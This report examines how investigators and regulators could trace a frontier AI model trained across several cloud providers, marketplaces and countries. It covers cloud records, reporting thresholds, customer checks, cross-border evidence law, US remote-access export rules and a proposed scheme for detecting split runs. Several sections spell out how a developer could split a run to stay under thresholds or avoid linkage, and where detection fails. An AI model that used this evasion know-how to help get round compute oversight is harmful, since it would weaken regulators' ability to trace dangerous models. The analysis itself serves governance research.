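A scattered group can also skip pre-training by starting from a published model, as Prime Intellect did when it built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B. As long as other developers keep publishing strong models, a group's own compute doesn't limit how capable a model it can release. The new model's weights would probably still resemble the original's, which could lead an investigator to the original developer but not to whoever did the later training.

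## What does each cloud provider see of a split run?

A developer that needs thousands of chips may rent them from several cloud companies. Each company then keeps the same kinds of records as the single provider in the earlier example, but only for its own share of the machines. It can often still name the customer, but it can't tell an investigator how large the whole run was.

### One run on six clouds

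Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and divides the work equally among six clouds. Each cloud performs 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 3.5 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly 1,600 chips for 90 days. Each cloud holds one copy of the model, and the copies synchronise over the internet with a method such as DiLoCo.

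| Record | Question | Answer if one cloud hosts the whole run | Answer from one of six clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Who rented the machines? | The account holder | The account holder for this part |
| Bills | When did the run take place, and how large could it be? | Dates and an upper limit for the whole run | Dates and an upper limit for this part |
| Traffic between machines, power draw | Did the machines train together? | Probably, for all the machines | Probably, for this cloud's machines |
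| Chip load | How much computing did they do? | A closer figure for the total | A closer figure for one sixth |
| Outgoing traffic | What left the site? | A file large enough to be the finished model | Regular exchanges, perhaps with the addresses of other sites |
| Saved copies of the model, if any remain | Which model did the run produce? | The complete model | Also the complete model, if every site held a full copy |
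| Code, data and settings | How did the developer train it? | Normally out of the cloud's sight | Normally out of the cloud's sight |

The last column gives neither the total size of the run nor a list of the sites. Ansari notes that cloud records in general have the same limit, because each provider's data covers only its own machines and nobody adds up the figures.

A less obvious effect of splitting the run is that it becomes harder to tell which model a customer trained. With a single provider, an investigator could at least look for a customer whose bill matched the compute estimated from the model's test scores. In this example, no customer at any of the six clouds has a bill for 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the investigator would search from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and each part, at 5 × 10^24, would fall just inside that range.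 But an investigator who suspected a six-way split would also have to divide the bottom of the range by six. The search would then start at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 350,000 chip-hours, and include many more customers who had nothing to do with the run.

Splitting the run also creates traffic between clouds, which is evidence that a run at a single site would not leave. If the clouds passed 8-bit updates around a ring once an hour, using the same method as INTELLECT-1's machines, each cloud would send about 830 gigabytes an hour. Over 90 days, each would send 1.8 petabytes, about 1,800 times the size of the finished model at two bytes per weight. Stronger compression would reduce this traffic considerably but not eliminate it. The volume should appear in each cloud's metering. The destination addresses would be in network logs, which a company may delete sooner than its billing records, and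 the addresses may lead only to a storage company or a private network service.

Deletion affects the questions unequally. Suppose that each cloud has a 90% chance of still holding its records when the investigator asks, and that the chances are independent:

all six sets survive: 0.9^6 ≈ 53%

at least one set survives: 1 − 0.1^6 = 99.9999%

The investigator needs all six sets to add up the run's compute from bills, but may need only one to get the customer's name. If any sets are missing, the investigator cannot work out an upper limit on the total from the remaining bills.

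### Where a reporting threshold has to lie

A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which someone must declare a run or a customer. Suppose each cloud applies a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the work it hosts. If a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is split equally among six clouds, each hosts 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so none of them reports anything. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover all six parts.

In general, when n clouds share a run of C FLOP equally, each hosts C/n, and a threshold T catches the parts only if:

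T < C/n

The rule is weaker when the shares are unequal. A threshold below C/n still catches at least one part, because the largest share is always at least the average, but smaller parts can escape. If one cloud hosted 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the other five hosted 10^24 each, a threshold of 10^25 would catch only the largest part. That might be enough for tracing, because the customer at the largest site could lead to the others.

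A regulator doesn't know n, but can estimate how high it might go. Seferis and Fist, who assume that fewer than ten clouds can host frontier training, suggest that clouds start flagging jobs at 10^24 FLOP when the legal limit is 10^26. Clouds would then flag every part of a 10^26 FLOP run split into as many as 100 equal parts. The margin has to be much larger than the number of clouds because a customer can hold several accounts at one cloud, or run several jobs there one after another.

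The margin can't grow indefinitely. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training run for BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been split into 58 parts of 10^22 FLOP each. On current hardware, each part would take about 7,000 chip-hours, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover anyone who rented a single eight-chip server for five weeks. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would have stayed under a threshold of 10^24 FLOP even without splitting.

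If each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, a threshold just above the largest existing models is harder to avoid by splitting a run, because the developer would need ten or more capable clouds to keep every part below the threshold. This protection weakens if better algorithms now produce most of the gains in ability, as Kaplan wrote of recent years, because a developer could build a stronger model with a much smaller increase in compute.

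Whether a customer reaches a threshold also depends on what the cloud counts. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that clouds take each customer's total chip-hours, which they already add up for billing, and convert them to FLOP. That total includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run, and could be two to four times the compute of the final run alone. If the developer in the example also spread all that work evenly across the clouds, each would count 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the customer might reach the higher threshold after all.

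Egan and Heim also suggested early warnings, for instance when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. Even without counting experiments, each part in the example reaches exactly 50% of 10^25. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, since frontier runs are so much larger than other work. If so, few customers would set off a warning without later crossing the threshold, and a cloud could look at each of them.

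The parts are also expensive enough for a cloud's staff to notice. At the $1.50 to $4 an hour that Prime Intellect advertised for H100s in 2024, each part would cost between $5 million and $14 million. Egan and Heim say that orders in the tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiating with a sales team, which gives the cloud a chance to check the customer before the work begins.

### Compute structuring

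Compute structuring means dividing a run so that no part triggers a reporting rule. The term comes from banking. US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers try to avoid a report by splitting a large deposit across several accounts or days. US law makes this a crime even if the money was legally obtained. Egan and Heim warned that developers could similarly break a large computing project into smaller ones that each stay below a threshold.

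The history of the bank rule suggests that structuring follows enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirement from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports from banks rose sharply, and so did evasion by their customers. A lack of known cases in computing is therefore weak evidence about what developers would do if a threshold were strictly enforced.

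Kryś and colleagues describe compute structuring as dividing a run into smaller workloads that train in parallel at different clouds. DiLoCo and similar methods make this far more practical. Seferis and Fist also use the term for workloads that run one after another, each starting from the partly trained weights from the previous one. Running workloads in sequence needs no new training method and little communication, so it would have been possible before DiLoCo.

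In the parallel version of the example, each cloud sees about 1,600 chips at work for 90 days, with regular traffic to other sites. In a sequential version, where the developer uses one cloud at a time, each sees nearly 10,000 chips at work for 15 days, with one large file arriving at the start and another leaving at the end. Each cloud bills 3.5 million chip-hours in both versions, so a threshold on total FLOP treats them alike. A rule also based on the cluster's speed or size would be more likely to catch the sequential version.

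Splitting a training run differs from splitting a cash deposit in two ways that matter for tracing. First, the parts of a run have to exchange updates or hand over weights, whereas ten deposits of $9,000 need no contact with one another. The clouds therefore have some record of the connection, even if none of them can interpret it alone. Second, a bank can recognise cash, but a cloud has to work out whether its customer is training a model.

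This makes evidence about the whole run only as good as each cloud's ability to recognise its part. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects to Seferis and Fist's view that clouds can detect structuring, on the grounds that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. The paper also explains why disguise has limits. A customer controls the software on a rented machine but not the hardware or the host system, and the backward pass of training uses energy that the machine's owner can measure.

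### Whose name is on the account

The example so far assumes that one customer has an account at every cloud. If that customer uses its own name, the same company, tax number or bank account should appear in all six customer files. An investigator who gets the name from one cloud can ask the other five about it, or contact the customer directly.

Subsidiaries complicate this, because a different one could sign each contract. Egan and Heim therefore propose checking a customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. They also expect clouds to look for a single organisation posing as several customers, as many clouds probably do already to enforce their own terms. That check would help link accounts at one provider, but it would not reveal that the same owner had another account at a competitor.

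Several customers can also pool their machines. Suppose six companies each rent chips from a different cloud and train one model together. Know-your-customer checks can identify every customer accurately and still not reveal the run, because each company appears in only one cloud's records. Even adding up each customer's compute across all clouds would show only six customers with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each.

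The links between pooled machines are mostly outside the cloud providers' customer records. The members may have a contract, pay one another or communicate with a coordinator, and their machines must exchange data. In INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect was the obvious place to look for these links. In Covenant-72B, the blockchain listed the pseudonyms of everyone who joined but not the clouds they used. The coordinator of such a run does not have to be a customer of any of the clouds, so an investigator could identify every account holder and still not know who organised the training.

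### Marketplaces and resellers

A developer may also rent machines through an intermediary. A reseller rents them from a cloud and passes them on, while a marketplace matches customers with many separate owners. The cloud or owner has records of what the machines did, but it may know only the intermediary, which has the records of the real customer.

*Top 70+ Cloud GPU Providers* (Dogan, 2026) lists 71 companies that rent out AI chips. They range from general cloud companies to AI specialists and community marketplaces, which combine machines from many small operators. An investigator would therefore have far more places to search for a small run than for a frontier run.

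Anyone can become a host on Vast.ai, one of the community marketplaces, by installing the company's software, listing a machine and setting a price, according to its *General FAQ*. Customers can choose to limit their search to data centres that Vast.ai has vetted. In June 2026, the company counted more than 17,000 chips from 1,400 hosts on its site, an average of about 12 per host.

That is plenty for a run like INTELLECT-1, which never used more than 112 chips at once. The six-cloud example would need nearly 10,000 H100s, which is more than half the total number of chips on the site. Many of the site's chips are consumer models, and most would lack the fast connections to other machines that a large model needs. Community marketplaces therefore matter mainly for tracing smaller models.

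A cloud company needs billing records and telemetry to operate, but someone who rents out a few chips at home may have little more than payment statements and an electricity bill. If the host's own logs are gone, the marketplace may have the only usable record of the rental.

The same marketplace can also make tracing easier. Its account records should list every machine a customer rented through it, whoever owned the hardware. If a developer used one account to rent from 20 hosts, one request to the marketplace could replace 20 requests to the hosts. An investigator who knew of only one host could get the marketplace's name from it and then find the other 19. This works only if the developer used one marketplace and one account.

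How well intermediaries can identify their customers varies:

- MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) require both hosts and renters to upload government identification, confirm an email address and phone number, and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present. MicroDC is a little-known marketplace, so its rules say little about the industry as a whole.
- Runpod requires hosts in its Community Cloud, the part of its service that uses other people's machines, to complete know-your-customer checks. Its terms ask users to declare that they are not on US sanctions lists or in an embargoed country, according to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*. A false declaration can cost users their account, but a declaration does not establish who they are.
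- SF Compute makes its marketplace subject to US export controls and sanctions, and requires customers to pay before it delivers the machines. It can also store their payment methods, which gives an investigator a financial trail.

Runpod's check on hosts helps identify a machine's owner, but tracing a model depends more on identifying the renter. Marketplaces have their own reasons to check hosts carefully, since they pay hosts and rely on them to handle customers' data properly. A renter who pays in advance poses less commercial risk.

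Large clouds have not always asked for much more to open an account. The customer agreement from AWS (2022), Amazon's cloud business, required a valid email address and form of payment. A customer who wanted thousands of chips would normally also have had to deal with sales staff, but someone renting a few servers might not have.

Resellers can add links to the chain. A cloud may rent to a reseller, which rents to a marketplace, which rents to a contributor in someone else's run. Each link requires another request, and tracing stops at the first company that kept no record of its customer. Egan and Heim recommend that clouds investigate anyone to whom a customer sublets its machines, where relevant. This would shorten the chain, but only for customers large enough to be checked.

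### Ordinary reasons to use several clouds

Leading developers already buy openly from several clouds. In November 2025, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS, in addition to large commitments to Microsoft and Oracle. The same month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, a few weeks after announcing a deal for access to up to a million of Google's AI chips, although it named Amazon as its main cloud and training partner.

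A developer may need more chips or power than any single supplier has available at the time. A second supplier also improves the developer's bargaining position and is a backup if the first has an outage. Some chips, such as Google's, are available mainly from the company that designs them. Power is likely to become a stronger reason to use several suppliers. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

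These contracts don't show that either company has trained one model across several clouds. A developer could train on one cloud and serve users from another, or train a different model on each. If a developer instead uses several sites that belong to one cloud provider, that provider can add up the customer's records itself.

Companies of this size are unlikely to fall below a threshold at any one cloud. Spread evenly over seven years, OpenAI's contract with AWS is worth about $5.4 billion a year. At $4 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy nearly 2 × 10^27 FLOP annually, almost 200 times the 10^25 threshold. AWS would certainly know that it had a very large customer, but it could not tell from its own bills how much of that computing went into one model, or how much more the same model received elsewhere.

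Accounts at several clouds are poor evidence of concealment, because honest developers have them too. Regular traffic between the clouds during training is better evidence of a split run. But a declared run would produce the same traffic, so an investigator would also have to check what the developer had reported.

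## What happens when the records lie in several countries?

A split run may also cross borders, as INTELLECT-1 did. Even if a cloud company abroad holds every record of its part of the run, an investigator needs a lawful way to get them. Getting them can take ten days or most of a year, and in some countries it may be impossible. Meanwhile, the provider keeps deleting old records on its normal schedule.

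### Asking a company in another country

The quickest way for a foreign government to get records is to ask the cloud company for them. US law lets the company voluntarily hand over a customer's name, bills and connection records, but generally not the files the customer stored. A willing company could therefore identify an account holder within days, though it can also refuse. The government would need a formal order to get a saved copy of the model.

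A formal request usually goes through a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which countries agree to collect evidence for each other's criminal cases:

1. A prosecutor writes a request describing the crime and the records needed.
2. The prosecutor's justice ministry sends it to its counterpart abroad.
3. Officials there check it against the treaty and local law, and a local prosecutor asks a court for an order.
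4. The provider obeys the order, and the records travel back through both ministries.

In 2013, President Obama's review group on intelligence found that requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average. The European Commission used the same average in 2018. Both figures are old, but there is little reason to think the wait has become shorter. In *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*, Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, lists rising demand among the main obstacles to getting electronic evidence. Many countries also help only if the conduct is a crime under their own law, and failing to report a training run may not be one.

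The US CLOUD Act of 2018 offers two shortcuts. US investigators can order an American company to produce data it controls wherever it stores that data, including in a Malaysian data centre. The US can also sign agreements that let each country's investigators send orders directly to companies in the other in cases of serious crime. The UK's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU opened talks on one in 2019.

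Since 18 August 2026, when the EU's e-Evidence Regulation began to apply, authorities in one member state have been able to send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has 10 days to comply, or 8 hours in an emergency, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. The EU's older procedure could take up to 120 days. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* adds that the orders work in every member state except Denmark, and that ignoring one can cost a provider up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. The orders also reach US companies that offer services in the EU, because those companies must appoint representatives there. Many orders will probably go to Ireland, where big technology companies store and process large amounts of data, according to The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital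 evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026).

In March 2026, the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the companion directive on representatives, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU’s E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). On the day the Regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states. The system is too new to show how often providers meet the ten-day legal deadline.

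The Regulation applies only to criminal proceedings (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*), so a regulator who just wants to check a developer's declared compute can't use it. It covers four kinds of data: subscriber, IP address, traffic and content data (Bird & Bird, *e–Evidence Regulation*). Names and payment details count as subscriber data, and saved models count as content. To get content and most traffic data, investigators need a judge's approval and, as a rule, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Readings of chip load and power draw are harder to place in these categories. Companies that rent out bare chips might argue that the Regulation doesn't apply to them, because it covers data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of the service.

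### Records that expire first

A production order covers only data that the provider has stored at the time of the order, as Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes. Providers tend to keep bills for years because tax and accounting laws require it, but technical logs often last only weeks or months. By default, AWS shows customers 90 days of account activity, while Google Cloud keeps most log entries for 30 days and records of administrators' actions for 400 days. On both services, customers have to turn on detailed logs of network traffic themselves. The companies may keep internal records for longer, but EU privacy law discourages this because it bars them from keeping personal data, including many IP addresses, for longer than they need it.

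An investigator can ask a provider to freeze records while the slower request goes through. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a preservation order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. US law provides for 90 days, renewable for another 90. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime also run 24-hour contact points through which they can ask one another to freeze data for at least 60 days.

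None of this helps if a provider has deleted its logs or a volunteer never kept any. The volunteer's internet company might still have records of which customer was using a particular IP address on a particular day, but only until those records expire.

### Laws that forbid an answer

Some providers have the records but may be legally barred from handing them over. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the main example. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. A company that does so faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million and the loss of its licence if the consequences are serious. China and the United States have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2001, so American prosecutors can request the records through it. But Chinese officials decide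 whether to grant such requests, and they may see little benefit in helping to investigate a leading Chinese developer.

Whether Article 36 applies depends on where the data is, regardless of who owns it. If a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia, the rule does not cover the data centre's bills and telemetry, but covers the training logs and code kept at the developer's Beijing office.

The EU has a milder restriction. Article 48 of the GDPR, its data protection law, lets member states recognize or enforce a foreign court order for personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. An American cloud company with a customer file in Ireland could therefore receive a valid US order for the file and still need a separate legal ground under EU law to send it.

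### One run in three countries

Suppose a developer trains a model from 31 January to 31 March 2027 on machines from three cloud companies. One is in Ireland, one is in the United States, and one is in a country with no legal assistance agreement with France. The run takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, split equally among the companies, so each hosts about 490 H100s for 60 days. The sites synchronise by passing updates around a ring. On 1 June, someone uses the published model to commit a serious crime, and a French prosecutor opens a case. All three companies keep bills for years but delete traffic logs and telemetry after 90 days.

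By 1 June, the logs go back only to 3 March, so more than half of the run is missing. Another day's entries expire each day, until the last expire on 29 June.

| Provider | Route | Name and bills arrive | Traffic logs and telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | EU production order | Mid-June 2027 | Mid-June, covering most of March |
| United States, with a representative in the EU | EU production order | Mid-June 2027 | Mid-June, covering most of March |
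| United States, without one | Request to freeze data, then a treaty request | About April 2028 | About April 2028, or lost if the freeze came too late |
| Country without an agreement | Request through diplomats | Unpredictable, perhaps never | Lost by 29 June, unless the company chooses to save them |

The table assumes that every order meets its deadline and that no EU–US agreement has taken effect by then. Getting saved files from the American company could take longer, even if it has a representative in the EU, because US law generally bars the company from giving stored content to a foreign government. A treaty request takes about 300 days on average, so a US freeze on the data, which lasts at most 180 days if renewed only once, could expire first. Under the Budapest Convention, if the request arrives in time, the data stays frozen until the country receiving the request decides on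 it.

Suppose the Irish and American records arrive but the third set doesn't. If the same customer appears in both, the prosecutor has a suspect. The two bills add up to 1.4 million chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but they don't show how much computing took place at the third company.

The traffic logs, however, can show that a third site existed, because both surviving logs should contain an address that belongs to neither known company. The amount of traffic also depends on the number of sites. Under the ring formula used for INTELLECT-1, each site sends 1 full update per exchange if there are two sites, 1.33 if there are three and 1.5 if there are four. The published model reveals how many weights an update covers, so an investigator who also knew how the developer compressed the updates could work out the number of sites from one company's log.

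The third site's share of the work is harder to estimate. If the developer used standard DiLoCo with the same batch size everywhere, the third site did as much training as each of the others, which brings the total to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This reasoning fails if the sites worked at different speeds, as Decoupled DiLoCo allows. A training log left on rented storage in Ireland or the United States would be much better evidence. If it recorded the token count for the whole run, investigators could use C = 6ND to calculate the total without the third country's help.

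Neither set of records would identify the third customer if a different company had rented those machines.

### Chinese developers on rented machines

The known cases of developers training abroad are simpler than this. US export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so some have rented machines elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia. In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from an unnamed Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The same month, the *Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's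 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

As far as these reports show, this was ordinary training at one site at a time. None of them mentions DiLoCo or a run split between countries. An investigator would have needed Malaysia or Indonesia to cooperate, but might have found most of a run's machine records at a single company there.

The details became public mainly because people talked to journalists. Nvidia has since tried to limit such rentals itself. It now requires overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

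### US rules on remote access

Until recently, US export rules generally allowed such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that the rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that required a licence to ship to China.

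In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on the 19th. Under its main test, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

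"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. Here is how some of the runs and rentals discussed so far would compare if all the machines served Chinese companies:

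| Machines | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 at its peak: 112 H100s | 1.8 million | 15% |
| Covenant-72B in an average round: about 195 B200s | 7.0 million | 59% |
| One site in the three-country example: 490 H100s | 7.8 million | 65% |
| That example's two sites outside the United States, added together: 980 H100s | 15.5 million | 129% |
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia: about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 690% |

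The rule clearly covers a rental the size of INF Tech's. Whether it covers the three-country example depends on whether BIS would add the sites together. BIS does this for "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to check whether this applies to them. It is less clear whether two unrelated companies' data centres become linked because a customer synchronises a model between them. The companies might not know about each other, and the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows.

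The rule could help tracing most through the paperwork it creates. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage requiring data centres and chip exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan notes that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A separate licensing rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, requires applicants to list remote users with a location or ultimate parent in China or seven other places. A US investigator might then find a customer's name in the government's own files instead of waiting months for a foreign provider to disclose it.

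Congress is also considering two bills. The Cloud Security Act, a House bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would require a licence for remote access itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). It could therefore cover machines that never leave the United States, whereas the BIS rule controls the export and transfer of chips.

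The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's tracker, also titled *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it in August. In late November, senators from both parties promised tighter controls on chip exports, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. It was unclear whether a new bill would include the Act's licence for remote access.

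## Can providers put their records back together?

An investigator who has records from several clouds still has to work out which of them belong to the same run. Seferis and Fist's paper on compute structuring, presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, has the most detailed proposal for doing this. Clouds would report their large workloads to one another or to a shared body, which would add up those that belong together. The scheme is meant to catch runs that are still under way, but the same data would help trace who trained a model.

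### Five assumptions

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting a split run is probably feasible, provided five things are true:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten clouds can host frontier training | Plausible for frontier runs, but dozens of companies can host smaller pieces |
| Clouds can record each workload's hardware, duration, traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code | Mostly true, since Heim and colleagues found that clouds already collect most of this |
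| Clouds know who their customers are | Partly true, because customers can fake many of the details |
| Clouds report large workloads and their owners to one another or to a central body | "Only partially implemented", according to Seferis and Fist |
| A developer wants the finished model within about 18 months | Reasonable while AI improves quickly |

Under the last assumption, the scheme only has to slow secret training enough that the model is out of date when it's finished. Seferis and Fist would count it a success if evading detection took three years or more. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that at current rates of progress, any run longer than about four and a half months would be beaten by one that started later with better chips, methods and funding. If a treaty slowed the whole field, that limit would rise to about two years,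 still short of the three-year threshold.

### How the scheme would work

One algorithm sorts individual workloads. If the customer says a job is training, the cloud provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total compute, its computing speed and the traffic between its servers with fixed limits, called C, R and B respectively. A job above all three limits counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as something else.

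Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't stay under these limits by disguising a training job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the work that training needs. This argument is convincing for compute but less so for traffic, since DiLoCo removes most of the traffic between sites, although the servers within a site still need fast links.

Another algorithm then looks for split runs:

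1. Take one customer and collect all of its jobs that might be training, from every cloud.
2. Add up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D.
4. Add up combinations of both kinds.
5. Inspect the customer if any total exceeds the legal limit, or if the compute divided by the time exceeds R.

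The speed test in the last step is stronger than it looks. R should be low enough that a frontier run would take three to four years. If "frontier" means the EU's 10^25 FLOP and the period is three years:

R = 10^25 / (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 10^17 FLOP a second

In the earlier example of 3 × 10^25 FLOP split among six clouds, each cloud's share runs at:

5 × 10^24 / (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^17 FLOP a second

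Each cloud could therefore flag its own share without any data from the others. A developer who wants to finish quickly has to use a lot of computing power at once, and with fewer than ten capable clouds to spread it across, some of that use will be conspicuous. At this speed, the 90-day run would have to be split into more than 36 equal shares for each to fall below R.

The drawback is that the scheme would send inspectors to all the many companies that rent this much compute for lawful work, including running finished models. At 40% utilisation, 10^17 FLOP a second takes only about 270 H100s.

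### Which accounts belong together?

The speed test can flag a share of a run but can't measure the whole run. Calculating the total requires all the shares, and the summing algorithm starts from a customer's identity. It therefore can't add up a run split among subsidiaries that nobody has linked, or among separate companies that pool their machines.

Seferis and Fist suggest protecting privacy by reporting customer identifiers instead of legal names. Each customer's identifier would have to match across clouds, or the body receiving the reports couldn't add up that customer's records. Clouds might, for example, derive a code from each customer's tax number using the same secret key. But two subsidiaries with different tax numbers would get different codes, so someone would still have to research who owns them. Heim and colleagues list reliably linking cloud accounts to real people or companies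 as an unsolved problem, and warn that AI-generated identity documents could make this harder.

The shared body could instead group any jobs that exchange a lot of data, whoever owns them. That would catch pooled machines, but every cloud would have to report which addresses its large customers contact. This is much more intrusive than reporting totals.

### Evidence from small experiments

Seferis and Fist were confident that providers could put together the records of a run split in parallel, because the parts must keep exchanging data. They pointed out that even if a frontier run's traffic were cut a thousandfold, a great deal of traffic would remain, probably at regular intervals. They also doubted that low-communication training would work at frontier scale, because the experiments they cited had trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each.

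That doubt is now weaker, because Covenant-72B has 72 times as many parameters as the largest of those models, and Google has tested DiLoCo variants with simulated failures among more than a million chips. No published run has shown that scattered machines with many owners can train a frontier model, but a detection scheme can no longer rely on the method failing above 1 billion parameters.

Better compression also affects the choice of D. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of training steps, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. The model in the six-cloud example takes up 1 terabyte at two bytes per weight. If each step used 10 million tokens, training would take a million steps, and a thousandfold reduction would give:

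D = 1 TB × 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 TB

With INTELLECT-1's 8-bit updates, each cloud would send about 1,800 terabytes, well over the limit D. With SparseLoCo's compression and the same hourly exchanges, it would send about 30 terabytes and receive about 150, well under the limit. Anyone who looked would still notice the traffic, since 30 terabytes is 30 times the size of the finished model. A regulator would have to lower D as compression improves, and more innocent customers would then exceed it.

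Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if the parts of a model could train with almost no exchange of data. Researchers have trained parts of small models separately and combined them afterwards, but they have not done this at frontier scale. If that changed, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need chips that can certify what they have computed.

### Would the scheme have flagged Covenant-72B?

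Covenant-72B is a good test because Lidin and colleagues published most of the necessary figures. The run was public, so using it to test the scheme does not imply any evasion by the contributors. The calculation assumes that a contributor rented one cloud server with eight B200 chips and took part in all of the roughly 5,500 rounds.

| Limit | Value assumed here | One worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
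| Total compute, C | 10^24 FLOP, as Seferis and Fist suggest | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Under |
| Speed, R | 10^17 FLOP a second, from the EU's threshold | 4 × 10^15 FLOP a second | Under |
| Traffic between servers, B | The speed of fast data-centre links | None, with only one server | Under |

The sorting algorithm would have labelled this job as something other than training, so the job would never have reached the summing algorithm. An honest contributor might have declared the job as training, in which case it would have moved on to the data-exchange test.

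At about 2 gigabytes a round, each worker sent 11 terabytes in total. It received up to 170 terabytes, if it downloaded every other accepted update in full. To set D, take the model's size at two bytes per weight (145 gigabytes) and multiply by 165,000 steps (30 for each round). That gives 24,000 terabytes, which is roughly what a worker would have sent in ordinary data parallelism. The result then depends on what "a few orders of magnitude" means:

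| Reduction | D | Data sent (11 TB) | Data sent and received (about 180 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 240 TB | Under | Under |
| 1,000-fold | 24 TB | Under | Over |
| 10,000-fold | 2.4 TB | Over | Over |

These figures leave out downloads of training data and checkpoints. The number of rounds may be too low, because the final checkpoint is numbered 6,190, but more rounds would raise D and the traffic equally. The traffic may be too high. Sending 2 gigabytes at the 110 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues assumed would take about two and a half minutes, but they report that the whole exchange took 70 seconds. Halving the traffic would not change any of the results in the table. Using the size of a frontier model, as Seferis and Fist intend, would raise D and make a flag less likely.

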